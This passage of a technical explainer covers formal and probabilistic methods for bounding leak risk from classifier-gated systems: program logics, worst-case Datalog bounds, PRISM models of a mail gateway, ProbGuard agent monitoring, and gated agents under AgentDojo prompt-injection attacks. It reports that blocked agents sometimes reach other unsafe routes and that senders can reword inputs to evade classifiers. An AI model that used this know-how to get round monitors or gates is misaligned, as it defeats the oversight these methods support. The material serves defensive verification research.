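This means that from any starting state in which Φ holds, the probability that Ψ is false after *c* has run is at most *β*. Φ and Ψ are ordinary formulas that don't mention probability, which keeps most of the proof the same as for a program without randomness. The number follows a few rules:

- If one step follows another, their failure probabilities add up.
- For an "if", the larger of the two branches' probabilities is enough, because only one branch runs.
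- A loop that runs at most *k* times has a failure probability of at most *kβ*, where *β* is the figure for one pass.
- To prove two properties of the same program together, add their failure probabilities.

Suppose text extraction loses part of an attachment 1 per cent of the time and the classifier misses personal data 2 per cent of the time. The probability that personal data gets through is then at most 3 per cent for one attachment and at most 9 per cent for a mail with up to three attachments. Barthe and colleagues proved that their rules never give a figure below the true failure probability.

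The bound has to hold from every starting state, which complicates applying it to a classifier. If the document is part of the starting state, a deterministic classifier misses it with probability 0 or 1, so the average miss rate of 2 per cent doesn't apply. To use that rate, the proof has to treat the arrival of the document as a random step inside the program. Barthe and colleagues also allow calls to unknown outside code, which can choose later inputs after seeing earlier outputs. If such code chooses the document, the proof can't use the average miss rate and needs a bound that holds for every document.

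Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi automated proofs of this kind in *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018). For each random step, a solver chooses a property to assume about the result and adds the probability that the assumption is false. Their simplest example flips a fair coin and then fails with probability *p* on one side and *p*/2 on the other, so the true failure rate is 0.75*p*. Adding the two branches' failure probabilities gives a bound of 1.5*p*, while taking the larger gives *p*, the bound they wanted. The method can't use the sharper bounds available for independent errors, but they considered the automation well worth that loss.

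A later logic, Eris, gives the exact figure for the coin example. In *Error Credits*, Aguirre, Haselwarter and colleagues (2024) treat the permitted failure probability as an allowance that a proof can split, keep for later or use. At a random step, the proof can assign different amounts to different outcomes, as long as the average stays within the allowance. In the coin program, one side requires *p* and the other *p*/2, so the average is 0.75*p*. Similarly, if a mail were equally likely to have any number of attachments from 0 to 10, a 3 per cent risk per attachment would require an allowance of 15 per cent per mail, compared with 30 per cent under the loop rule above.

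Eris is hard to apply when unknown code runs after a random draw. In an example from *Elton* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a program draws a secret from *N* + 1 numbers and an adversary tries to guess it. If the adversary guesses first, Eris can prove that the guess is right with a probability of at most 1/(*N* + 1), because the proof uses its budget to exclude that one number. If the draw comes first, the number to exclude isn't yet known. Elton gets the same bound by postponing the draw in the proof until the program uses the result. The bound holds only if the adversary can't read the secret. The same condition would apply to a gateway that picked one of ten classifiers at random for each mail, since a sender who could find out the choice in advance could tailor the mail to that classifier.

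*Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) extends related methods to programs with several threads. Other logics, such as the one in *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (2019), can prove independence instead of assuming it. That paper's examples are cryptographic protocols. The approach works when the program itself generates the random values, but it doesn't help with two classifiers run on the same document, because whether their errors are independent depends on the documents and on how the models were trained.

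### The cost of an early threshold

All of these rules start from errors in yes-or-no answers. A gateway that has the classifiers' scores can instead combine them first and then decide yes or no, which can change the decision.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which an agent is about to send text to an outside service. A policy forbids this if the text draws on any message that mentions a certain company. One earlier message contains unreleased revenue figures for a project with a code name, and a classifier gives it a 0.45 probability of referring to the company. A second message, which asks for a press release based on those figures, gets 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, neither counts as mentioning the company, so the policy allows the agent to send the text.

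If the two scores are accurate probabilities, the chance that at least one message refers to the company is between 0.45 and 0.70. Under independence it would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. An engine that compares the upper bound of 0.70 with a limit of 0.5 blocks the action. This is cautious, since the true probability could be as low as 0.45, which is below the limit.

The early threshold loses information because scores of 0.45 and 0.25 produce the same two answers as scores of 0.01 and 0.01. The company could compensate with a threshold of 0.25 for each of two messages, which keeps the sum below 0.5. But this would block a pair with scores of 0.30 and 0.01, whose combined risk is at most 0.31. With ten messages, the threshold for each would have to be 0.05.

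### Rules and a derivation graph

The engine can postpone the threshold over a whole agent run only if it has a record of how risk passes from one file or message to another. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use Datalog, a language of if-then rules. A Datalog engine starts from known facts and applies the rules until they produce no new facts.

In their main example, an agent redacts a.txt, joins the result to b.txt, copies the combined file and sends the copy to an outside supplier. The policy's question is whether the outgoing file is sensitive. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

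```
0.9 :: sensitive(a).
0.2 :: sensitive(b).
0.1 :: redaction_fails.

sensitive(redacted) :- sensitive(a), redaction_fails.
sensitive(joined)   :- sensitive(redacted).
sensitive(joined)   :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(outgoing) :- sensitive(joined).
```

The first two probabilities come from a classifier and the third from the redaction tool's past failure rate. The redacted file is sensitive only if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed. Two rules with the same left-hand side mean "or", so the joined file is sensitive if either part is.

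The derivation graph is a network with a node for each fact and each use of a rule, and arrows from causes to consequences. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that any such graph can be rewritten so that each derived fact depends directly on at most two others. For example, "A and B and C" becomes "D and C", where D is a new fact that means "A and B".

Older probabilistic logic languages, such as ProbLog, assume that the starting facts are independent. Wang and colleagues built Praline, a version of Datalog, to handle facts whose dependence is only partly known. One of their example programs estimates the chance that a patient with chest pain has heart disease, using two tests that nobody has run yet. Treating the test results as independent gives 0.07 per cent. The program also assigns a high probability to an abnormal result on one test given chest pain and a high result on the other. The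 range consistent with all the stated probabilities is 1.5 to 2.1 per cent.

Praline gives each combination of related facts its own unknown probability, much as PAPL does, and finds the smallest and largest probabilities the result could have. It treats facts in separate groups as independent, so it has to multiply their probabilities, which makes the problem hard to solve. The exact method finished on only 12 of 30 test programs within three hours. A faster version starts from rough limits like those in the table above and tightens them by calling a solver repeatedly. It finished all 30, half of them in under a second, but the largest took nearly 24 minutes.

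### The worst case over all joint distributions

Solko-Breslin and colleagues first set up an exact calculation that assumes nothing about dependence. A "world" is one way of marking every fact true or false. The example has six facts (three given and three derived), so there are 2⁶ = 64 worlds. The unknowns are the probabilities of the worlds, and they have to meet these conditions:

1. No probability is negative, and they add up to 1.
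2. A world that breaks a rule has probability 0. For example, the joined file can't be harmless if b.txt is sensitive.
3. The worlds in which a.txt is sensitive have a total probability of 0.9, and likewise 0.2 for b.txt and 0.1 for a failed redaction. If the company knows only a range for one of these, the total has to lie in that range.

The calculation then maximises the total probability of the worlds in which the outgoing file is sensitive. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, because both the conditions and the total only add up unknowns. For the file example the answer is 0.300, and one distribution that reaches it is:

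| a.txt sensitive | Redaction fails | b.txt sensitive | Probability | Outgoing file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.1 | Sensitive |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 | Sensitive |
| Yes | No | No | 0.6 | Harmless |
| No | No | No | 0.1 | Harmless |

In this distribution, redaction fails only when a.txt is sensitive, so every failure is harmful. It never fails when b.txt is sensitive, so the two sources of risk never overlap and the total risk is the sum of their probabilities.

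Under independence, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the outgoing file with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. If the company blocks sends with a risk of 0.30 or more, it would block this one under the worst-case calculation and allow it under the independent one. The actual risk could be as low as 0.2 or higher than 0.272, so the independent result is not a cautious estimate.

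The gap is modest here, but it can be much larger. Suppose an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file, and the tool fails with probability 0.1. If the failures were independent, both runs would fail with probability 0.01. But if the tool overlooks a name the first time, it will probably overlook it the second time, so the probability that both runs fail could be as high as 0.1.

### A smaller calculation that is still sound

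The number of worlds doubles with every fact. With 40 facts there are about a trillion, far too many for a check that has to finish before the agent's next action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability that each fact is true and that each pair of facts is true together. For 40 facts, this takes a table of 861 numbers.

These numbers are enough to express the rules on average, because each derived fact depends on at most two others. The probability of an "and" is the probability that both facts are true. The probability of an "or" is the sum of the two facts' probabilities minus the probability that both are true.

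The table also has to be positive semidefinite. This means that for any constant and any weights on the facts, if we add the constant to the weights of the true facts and square the total, the average square implied by the table can't be negative. Every real distribution meets this condition, since squares are never negative. Maximising a linear quantity under such a condition is called semidefinite programming, and standard solvers do it in time polynomial in the number of facts.

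If the company knows that two facts are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent, it can add this as a condition. The condition compares a joint probability with the product of two unknowns. The solver can't handle that product directly, so the method replaces it with a new unknown bounded by linear inequalities.

The smaller program is sound because its maximum can't be lower than the exact program's. Any joint distribution that meets the exact program's conditions has individual and pairwise probabilities that meet every condition of the smaller program and give the outgoing file the same probability of being sensitive. The smaller program's maximum may be higher, because its conditions also allow some tables of probabilities that no distribution could produce. If that maximum is within the company's limit, the exact worst case is too.

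How much higher the bound is depends on the conditions. The paper's conditions don't require the joint probability of two facts to be at least zero and no larger than either individual probability. Without that requirement, the table for the file example can assign a probability of 0.18 to a.txt being sensitive and redaction failing, although redaction fails with probability only 0.1. The final bound is then about 0.50. Adding the Fréchet limits for every pair keeps the method sound and brings the bound back to 0.300. The method's results in the evaluation were so close to the exact ones that the software probably includes similar limits.

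Even with those limits, the method can fail to account for repeated information. If an agent makes two copies of b.txt and joins them, the result is sensitive with probability 0.2. The exact program gives this value because it excludes worlds in which the copies differ. The smaller program only requires each copy to have the same probability of being sensitive as the original, so it allows the two copies to never be sensitive together, which gives 0.4.

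### Agreement with the exact program

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench. The shell sequences never sent anything out, so the researchers added a final sharing step to each. They generated the classifiers' probability ranges and the redaction failure rates at random. They used the exact linear program to determine the correct decision for a given risk limit, so they left out cases with more than 12 input facts and rules, for which that program was too slow.

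They compared the method with Praline, with a Monte Carlo simulation that assumed independence, and with fixed thresholds for each fact. For the fixed thresholds they tried nine values and reported the one with the best overall trade-off. At a risk limit of 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Required blocks made, Intercode | Correct share of blocks, Intercode | Required blocks made, ATBench | Correct share of blocks, ATBench |
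|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Monte Carlo | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Fixed thresholds | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The semidefinite program also made every required block at limits of 0.2 and 0.8. It made unnecessary blocks only on ATBench at 0.8, where 98.3 per cent of its blocks were correct, compared with 99.6 per cent for Praline. Praline made unnecessary blocks when it reached a 15-second time limit and used its rough bounds instead.

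The semidefinite program took 221 milliseconds on average for Intercode and 303 for ATBench, while Praline took about 1.0 and 7.2 seconds. Praline was faster on six larger tasks from its own benchmarks, which involve finding leaks in cryptographic software. It took 0.33 seconds, and the semidefinite program took 1.9. The researchers ran Praline with different solvers from those its developers had used, so it may be able to run faster than these timings show.

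Assuming independence explains only part of Monte Carlo's shortfall. The simulation also picked each probability at random from its range, while the worst case for these policies always lies at the top of the range. When the researchers used the top of each range instead, Monte Carlo made 96, 83 and 94 per cent of the required blocks on Intercode at the three risk limits, up from 60, 70 and 64. Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. When the researchers declared all input files positively correlated, the true worst case fell, but the simulation's estimate didn't. At a limit of 0.2, only 61 per cent of its blocks were then correct, compared with 98 per cent for the semidefinite program.

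The evaluation measures how closely each method reproduces the exact worst-case calculation, not how much sensitive data leaks. Because the probabilities are random, there is no true answer to whether a file was sensitive, and a "missed" block means only that the worst-case risk was above the limit. The fixed thresholds might do better or worse on real files than in the table. The figures also don't measure how much harmless work a worst-case rule would stop, because a block counts as correct whenever the exact program also blocks.

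### Long runs, unknown tools and attackers

Worst-case bounds grow as an agent handles more material. Suppose it keeps adding files to one document, and each file is sensitive with a probability of at most 2 per cent. The bound on the probability that the document contains a sensitive file is 50 per cent after 25 files and 100 per cent after 50, which is uninformative. If the files were independent, the bounds would be about 40 and 64 per cent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that any method which assumes nothing about dependence has this problem, because there is a joint distribution in which no two files are sensitive together. Better information about correlations would help, but somebody has to justify it. The system could also ask the user to approve actions when the bound gets too high, but people who see many such prompts tend to stop reading them.

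The method also requires a description of what each tool does to sensitive data. A copy of a file is as sensitive as the original, joining files combines their sensitivity, and a new empty file is harmless. Even in the simple Intercode tasks, some commands run other commands, and the researchers had to model these by hand. Agents in real use often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance. If the description of a tool is incomplete, an attacker may be able to move data in a way that the rules don't track. This is easier for the mail gateway, which handles a few fixed operations on attachments.

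The linear program covers every possible dependence between errors, but it takes the individual error rates as given. If the redaction tool fails on 40 per cent of payroll files and the agent is working on payroll, the program still uses the tool's average error rate of 0.1.

An attacker could exploit this. Solko-Breslin and colleagues rule it out by assuming that attackers can't influence when a tool fails, although their attacker can plant instructions for the agent and knows the policy, the tools and their failure rates. They suggest the assumption could hold if the tools read only trusted inputs or resist changes an attacker could make, but they leave others to check this. If a sender can word a document so that the redaction tool always fails on it, the correct failure probability for that document is 1, and the worst case in the file example rises from 0.300 to 1.

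## Repeated requests and probabilistic model checking

A sender can try again after a denial, but the classifier's 2.3 per cent upper bound applies to a single attempt. If the classifier's errors are independent across attempts, a document with personal data gets through within *k* attempts with probability at most 1 − 0.977ᵏ. That is 6.7 per cent for three attempts and about 21 per cent for ten. The company could cap the risk at 6.7 per cent by locking senders out after three denials.

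This arithmetic works for one sender who only resends one document. Real senders can mix harmless mail with forbidden mail, ask a colleague to try, or change the text. Probabilistic model checking can handle many such cases. An engineer describes how the system moves from state to state, and a program calculates the probability of an outcome, such as a leak, over every run the description allows.

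### The lockout as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to another. The probabilities of the moves out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system reached it. The chain for the lockout has five states: no denials, one denial, two denials, locked out, and leaked. From each of the first three, the chain moves to "leaked" with probability 0.023 and otherwise to the next state in the list. The last two states are final.

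The company might want the probability of ever reaching "leaked" to be at most 0.01. In PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities, this is P≤0.01 [ F leaked ], where F means "at some point". To check it, work backwards from the end:

- After two denials, the risk is 0.023.
- After one denial, it is 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.023, or about 0.045.
- At the start, it is 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.045, or about 0.067.

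The property fails. To keep the risk over three attempts within 1 per cent, the miss rate would have to be at most about 0.33 per cent. To show that, the company would need to test about 900 documents without a miss.

The chain describes one sender. Ten colleagues who all have the same payroll file get thirty attempts between them, and the risk rises to about 50 per cent. The company could also count denials by the document's hash, which would restore the limit of three for exact copies.

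### Letting the sender choose

In a Markov decision process, someone picks an action in each state, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain that fixing a rule for picking actions turns the process into a Markov chain. A model checker can therefore compute the highest probability of a leak over all such rules, which covers the most damaging sender the model allows.

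Suppose the lockout requires three denials in a row, and any delivered mail resets the count. In the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, the gateway might look like this:

```
mdp

const double m = 0.023;

module gateway
  denials : [0..3] init 0;
  leaked  : bool   init false;

  // send the forbidden document to an unapproved recipient
  [forbidden] !leaked & denials<3 -> m   : (leaked'=true)
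                                   + 1-m : (denials'=denials+1);

  // write to an approved recipient, which resets the count
  [approved]  !leaked & denials<3 -> (denials'=0);

  // after a leak or a lockout, nothing more happens
  [] leaked | denials=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F leaked ]` asks for the highest probability of a leak. The usual method, value iteration, gives "leaked" the value 1 and every other state 0, then repeatedly updates

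*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*(*s*′).

The values rise towards the true maximum, which here is 1. After each denial, the sender can write to an approved recipient, which rule A permits whatever the score, and start again. The risk *V* therefore satisfies *V* = 0.023 + 0.977*V*, whose only solution is 1. In ten requests, the sender can make seven attempts with the forbidden document, so the risk is about 15 per cent.

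A count that never resets closes this loophole, but it also includes false blocks. If the gateway wrongly blocks 2 per cent of a user's harmless mail to unapproved recipients, the user can expect a lockout after about 150 such mails. A count that resets each month would be a compromise, and the engineer could add the reset to the model.

Such models can grow very large. For example, tracking the denial counts of 100 users together takes 4¹⁰⁰ states. As with per-user mail limits, the engineer can check one user alone. When a model is too large to build, statistical model checking estimates the probability from simulated runs, which adds sampling error. Suilen and colleagues name PRISM and Storm as the well-known tools for probabilistic model checking.

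### Miss rates known only within bounds

The code treats 0.023 as the exact miss rate, but the test's four misses in 400 only give a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 0.34 to 2.3 per cent. An interval Markov decision process uses such ranges in place of exact probabilities. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM lets the engineer write an interval in place of any probability, and checks the property for all values in it. The gateway's `m` would become `[0.0034,0.023]`, and `1-m` would become `[0.977,0.9966]`.

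Suilen and colleagues describe this as a game in which an adversary called "nature" picks the probabilities. In the gateway model, nature and the sender both act to raise the risk of a leak. A higher miss rate is worse in every state, so nature always picks 0.023. With the lockout that never resets, the worst case is again 6.7 per cent.

Intervals can make the result too pessimistic when one unknown number appears in several places. For example, a new kind of document might have a miss rate between 10 and 40 per cent, and the company might ask how often a sender fails once and then succeeds. If both attempts have the same miss rate *m*, the probability is (1 − *m*)*m*, which is at most 0.24 in that range. An interval model allows the rate to be 10 per cent for the first attempt and 40 per cent for the second, which gives 0.36. This bound is still valid, but 50 per cent higher than necessary.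 Suilen and colleagues also cover models that include dependencies between the unknowns, which are often harder to solve.

A test with no misses gives an interval that starts at zero, so the model does not determine whether a leak is possible at all. This doesn't affect the maximum risk, but it matters for more complex temporal properties. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for these properties, such intervals turn verification into something like a game and require a special kind of automaton. The paper also derives probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples.

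### Resending and rewriting

The 6.7 per cent figure assumes that the classifier's errors are independent across attempts. If the classifier always gives the same result for the same document, the risk stays at 2.3 per cent. To model this, the engineer has to add a state variable for whether the classifier misses this document and draw its value once at the start. Without that variable, the chain treats every attempt as independent.

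Most stochastic classifiers probably lie between these extremes. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that a single run misses document *x*, so that the average of *p* over forbidden documents is *m*. If runs on the same document are independent of one another, *k* attempts leak it with probability

1 − E[ (1 − *p*(*X*))ᵏ ] ≤ 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ.

The inequality holds because (1 − *p*)ᵏ is a convex function of *p*. So 6.7 per cent is the worst case for three attempts with an unchanged document. If the runs aren't independent, the union bound still gives 3 × 2.3, or 6.9 per cent.

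Neither bound covers a sender who rewrites the document after each denial. The 400 test documents were a sample of what people write before the gateway has blocked them. After a denial, a sender might replace names with initials, delete the heading "Payroll" or paste the table in as a picture, and will keep whichever change works. The measured rate gives no bound for such text. In an interval model, the miss probability of a rewritten document can be anything from 0 to 1, so the maximum risk is 1 if the sender may rewrite even once. The lockout makes a search harder by allowing only two rewrites, but the remaining risk can't be calculated from the 2.3 per cent figure.

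The company could measure this case separately by giving employees labelled documents, asking them to get each one past the gateway in three tries, and counting how often they succeed. The result would apply to people about as skilled and determined as the testers.

### Uncertain attributes

Access-control researchers used PRISM before access policies called classifiers. *On missing attributes in access control* (Crampton, Morisset and Zannone, 2015) revisits requests that lack attributes and shows that PTaCL and XACML can report a set of possible decisions that differs from the decisions that could actually result.

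For example, the gateway could have one rule that permits a mail if it scores below 0.5 and another that permits it if it scores 0.5 or more. Every score then leads to "allow". But if the score is missing and the engine treats each condition as separately unknown, it also keeps the outcome in which neither rule applies. Crampton, Morisset and Zannone instead model attribute retrieval as a non-deterministic process and base the evaluation on that model.

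They then added probabilities to the retrieval process and implemented the evaluation in PRISM. For a request under rule B, the classifier service might return a low score with probability 0.7, a high one with 0.2 and nothing with 0.1. The request then has a 70 per cent chance of being allowed, regardless of whether that decision is right.

Morisset, Ravidas and Zannone (2020), in *On Attribute Retrieval in ABAC*, consider attributes that are retrieved but may be wrong, such as sensor readings. They calculate how accurate a policy's decisions are when its attributes have known error rates, and use this to choose between ways of retrieving the attributes. An exact solution takes time exponential in the number of attribute values, so they also develop estimates.

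### Learning the chain from recorded runs

An engineer can write down the gateway's chain by hand, but nobody can do that for an AI agent's behaviour. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chain from recorded runs. An expert first picks a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or about 17 per cent.

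ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every move that the expert considers possible, so that possible moves absent from the recordings don't get probability zero. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the probability, calculated by PRISM, that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Calculating the probabilities for all states in advance keeps the delay below 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states.

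In simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved most of the completed tasks but left over five times as many unsafe runs as stopping it at the same threshold. In a driving simulator, a threshold of 0.3 gave no false alarms in six safe scenarios. The false-alarm rate rose to 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7, which also gave the longest advance warnings, of up to 39 seconds.

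The method comes with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that, given enough recorded runs, the learned chain's probability of staying safe is within *ε* of the true one, with confidence 1 − *δ*. The number of observations needed in each state grows with log(1/*δ*) and with a factor that measures how much small errors in single moves can add up over a long run. For *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate that the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving models would need far more, because a car stays in the same state over 99.9 per cent of the time, which makes that factor very large. A weaker guarantee, which covers only the monitored property and omits the added counts, needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

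The experiments used 30 runs per model, which is too few for the guarantee to apply to those models. The results in the table are still evidence that the monitor helped in those tasks. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would be too loose for the mail gateway, since an error of 10 percentage points is far larger than the miss rates at issue. Reducing *ε* to 0.01 would take roughly ten to a hundred times as many observations under the stronger bound.

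The guarantee also assumes that the real system is a Markov chain over the chosen states. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an abstraction can leave out relevant history and that their bound doesn't cover the resulting error. For example, if a gateway's states don't record denials, a sender making a first attempt is in the same state as one who has just been denied twice.

### A risk budget for a whole session

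The company may prefer to limit the risk of a leak over a whole session, such as a day's mail from one user, without modelling what happens inside it. Ray gives two ways to do this. Let *H* be the number of decisions in a session (the horizon) and *δ* the permitted probability that the session contains a leak.

One way is to limit each decision's miss rate to *δ*/*H*. The union bound then keeps the session's risk within *δ*, even if the errors are correlated. A 5 per cent limit over 20 requests allows each decision a miss rate of 0.25 per cent. With 400 calibration documents, conformal risk control can just meet this target, because 1/401 is slightly below 0.25 per cent, but the threshold has to be the lowest score of any calibration document. With 21 requests, the target would fall below 1/401 and the gateway would have to block everything.

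If errors are independent and every request violates the policy, the risk over a session of *H* requests is exactly 1 − (1 − *β*)ᴴ, where *β* is the miss rate per decision. For 20 requests at 0.25 per cent, that is 4.9 per cent, only slightly below the union bound of 5 per cent. The bound is much looser when few requests are violations. If only a tenth of the 20 requests contain personal data, the risk under independence is about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of what the company was willing to accept.

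The other way is to calibrate on whole sessions. For each recorded session, the company takes the lowest score among the requests that should have been blocked. A threshold above that score would have let at least one of those requests through. Conformal risk control then works on these lowest scores as it did on single documents. With 400 sessions and a 5 per cent limit, the threshold is the 20th-lowest of these scores, with no division by *H*.

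Ray's version includes sessions with nothing to block, which count as safe at any threshold. If only a tenth of sessions contain a violation, a 5 per cent limit over all sessions would allow leaks in half of those sessions. The company can avoid this by calibrating only on sessions with a violation, though it then has to find enough of them. Whole sessions must also be exchangeable with future ones, a stronger assumption than exchangeability of single requests.

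### How blocking changes later requests

A further problem with calibrating on recorded sessions is that a sender may act differently after a mail is blocked. The calculation replays each session at different thresholds and assumes the sender would have sent the same mails at each one.

Ray proves that logs recorded without a gate are not enough to determine how a system will behave once a gate is added. The proof compares two systems with two requests each and a classifier that gives everything the same score. In both, the first request is a violation with probability *q*, and if the gate allows it, the second request is harmless. The systems differ only after a block, when the second request is harmless in system A but is a new violation with probability *p* in system B. With no gate, nothing is blocked, so the two systems produce identical logs.

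Systems A and B behave differently with a gate. A gate that blocks the first request and allows the second has no leaks in A but leaks with probability *p* in B. To prevent all leaks in B, the gate has to block both requests. It then blocks an expected (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) harmless requests, compared with 1 − *q* in A. The company cannot determine which system it has from the ungated logs and scores.

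This limits what the company can learn from a log-only trial. The trial can measure how often the classifier errs on the mail people send now. But no mail is denied during the trial, so it can't show whether people give up, resend or rewrite after a denial.

If the company does know how senders respond, it can put the gate's own decisions into the model as choices and calculate the best gate. Ray works through an invented example:

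- The first request scores high 40 per cent of the time. High-scoring requests are violations with probability 0.8, low-scoring ones with probability 0.2.
- If the gate allows the request, the session ends. If it blocks the request, a second one follows, and its score is always low.
- The second request is a violation with probability 0.6 after a blocked high score, and 0.02 after a blocked low score.

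A gate that blocks only high scores misses violations in 12 per cent of sessions on the first request. Retries add 24 percentage points, bringing the total risk to 36 per cent. To reduce the risk to 5 per cent, a gate that stores the first score has to block an average of 0.55 harmless requests per session. A gate that uses only the current score and whether this is the first or second request has to block 0.86, and one that applies the same score rule throughout has to block 1.14. Keeping a record of an earlier denial therefore considerably reduces the number of harmless requests blocked here, because a low score after a denial means something different from a low score on a first request.

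### Agents rerun with a gate

Ray also measured how a gate affects a running agent. The agent, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, worked through AgentDojo's tasks and attacks. Ray ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two judges as the gate. The judges scored every tool call before the agent executed it.

| | No gate | 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 3B judge, threshold 0.5 |
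|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but only by blocking over three-quarters of all calls. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85 per cent of calls and cut the completion rate from 26 to 16 per cent. The larger judge's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across all tasks.

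Ray then reran the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had worked, and compared the outcomes pair by pair. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Testing single calls could not have found the attacks that succeeded only with the gate, because blocking a call can't make that call more dangerous. Ray attributes these attacks to a blocked call sending the agent down a different path, which ended in another attack.

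Ray treats these cases as proof of feedback, but some of them may be chance. The agent's behaviour varied between runs even with the same settings. On the same 389 episodes without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded in the first run and 38 in the second. Variation of that size could explain the 5 cases with the 3B judge. The 22 cases with the 7B judge are harder to explain this way, but only repeated runs without a gate would show how many to expect by chance.

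A judge's results on single items also did not reliably predict its effect on the agent. Gemma-2-9B was among the better of the 23 judges Ray compared. At its strictest setting on the banking tasks, it blocked 35 per cent of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe supporting evidence from an experiment with agents that carry out customer transactions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, even with 94 per cent of unsafe actions blocked, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on a single study.

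The company could measure the mail gateway's session risk directly by running a trial in which the gateway enforces its decisions and people later read what went out. If the gateway leaked nothing in 300 independent sessions in which someone tried to send personal data, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the leak rate for such sessions was below 1 per cent. That figure would account for ordinary employees resending and rewriting messages. It would hold only for the threshold and lockout rule used in the trial, since changing either could change what senders do after a denial.

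## Verifying the classifier and bounding chosen inputs

A test with ordinary employees doesn't bound the miss probability for a sender who words a document to get it past the classifier. The test estimates the average miss probability over the violating documents that people normally send, but an attacker can choose the document with the highest miss probability among all those they can write. That probability can be 100 per cent even if the average is tiny. For example, a classifier might miss every document that contains a certain rare word. If none of the 400 test documents contains the word, the test can't reveal the problem, and calibrating on the same documents can't correct it.

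The attacker doesn't have to know about the word in advance. If one in a thousand ways of wording a payroll list scores below 0.5, an attacker with a private copy of the classifier has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 3,000 random tries. The attacker then submits only the version that works to the gateway, so a limit on denials makes no difference.

A guarantee against such a sender has to hold for every document in some set, not just on average. Neural network verification can prove statements of this kind, but only about whether the classifier's answer changes.

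### Intervals through a tiny network

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual verification problem. Given a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, the verifier has to show that no input in the set produces an unsafe output. The input set often contains everything within a small distance of one known input. For the gateway, it would contain a document with personal data and every altered version a sender may make of it, and the unsafe outputs would be scores below 0.5.

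A network with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let *a* and *b* be two numbers computed from the document (this *a* has nothing to do with approved recipients), and let

*h* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*), score = *h* + 0.5*b*.

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A document with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2 scores 0.9. Suppose the sender can change each input by up to 0.1, so that *a* lies in [0.4, 0.6] and *b* in [0.1, 0.3]. Interval propagation follows these ranges through the network:

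1. 2*a* lies in [0.8, 1.2], so 2*a* − *b* lies in [0.5, 1.1].
2. None of these values is negative, so *h* also lies in [0.5, 1.1].
3. 0.5*b* lies in [0.05, 0.15], so the score lies in [0.55, 1.25].

The score stays above 0.5 for every permitted change. There are infinitely many of them, so no amount of testing could establish this.

The true range is narrower, [0.65, 1.15]. Step 1 reaches its lowest value when *b* is 0.3, while step 3 reaches its lowest value when *b* is 0.1, and *b* can't be both. Interval propagation can make a range too wide but never too narrow, so it is sound but sometimes fails to prove something true. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

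### Tighter bounds and case splits

If the sender can change each input by 0.15, interval propagation gives a lower bound of 0.375 on the score, which is too low to prove anything useful. The true lowest score is 0.525.

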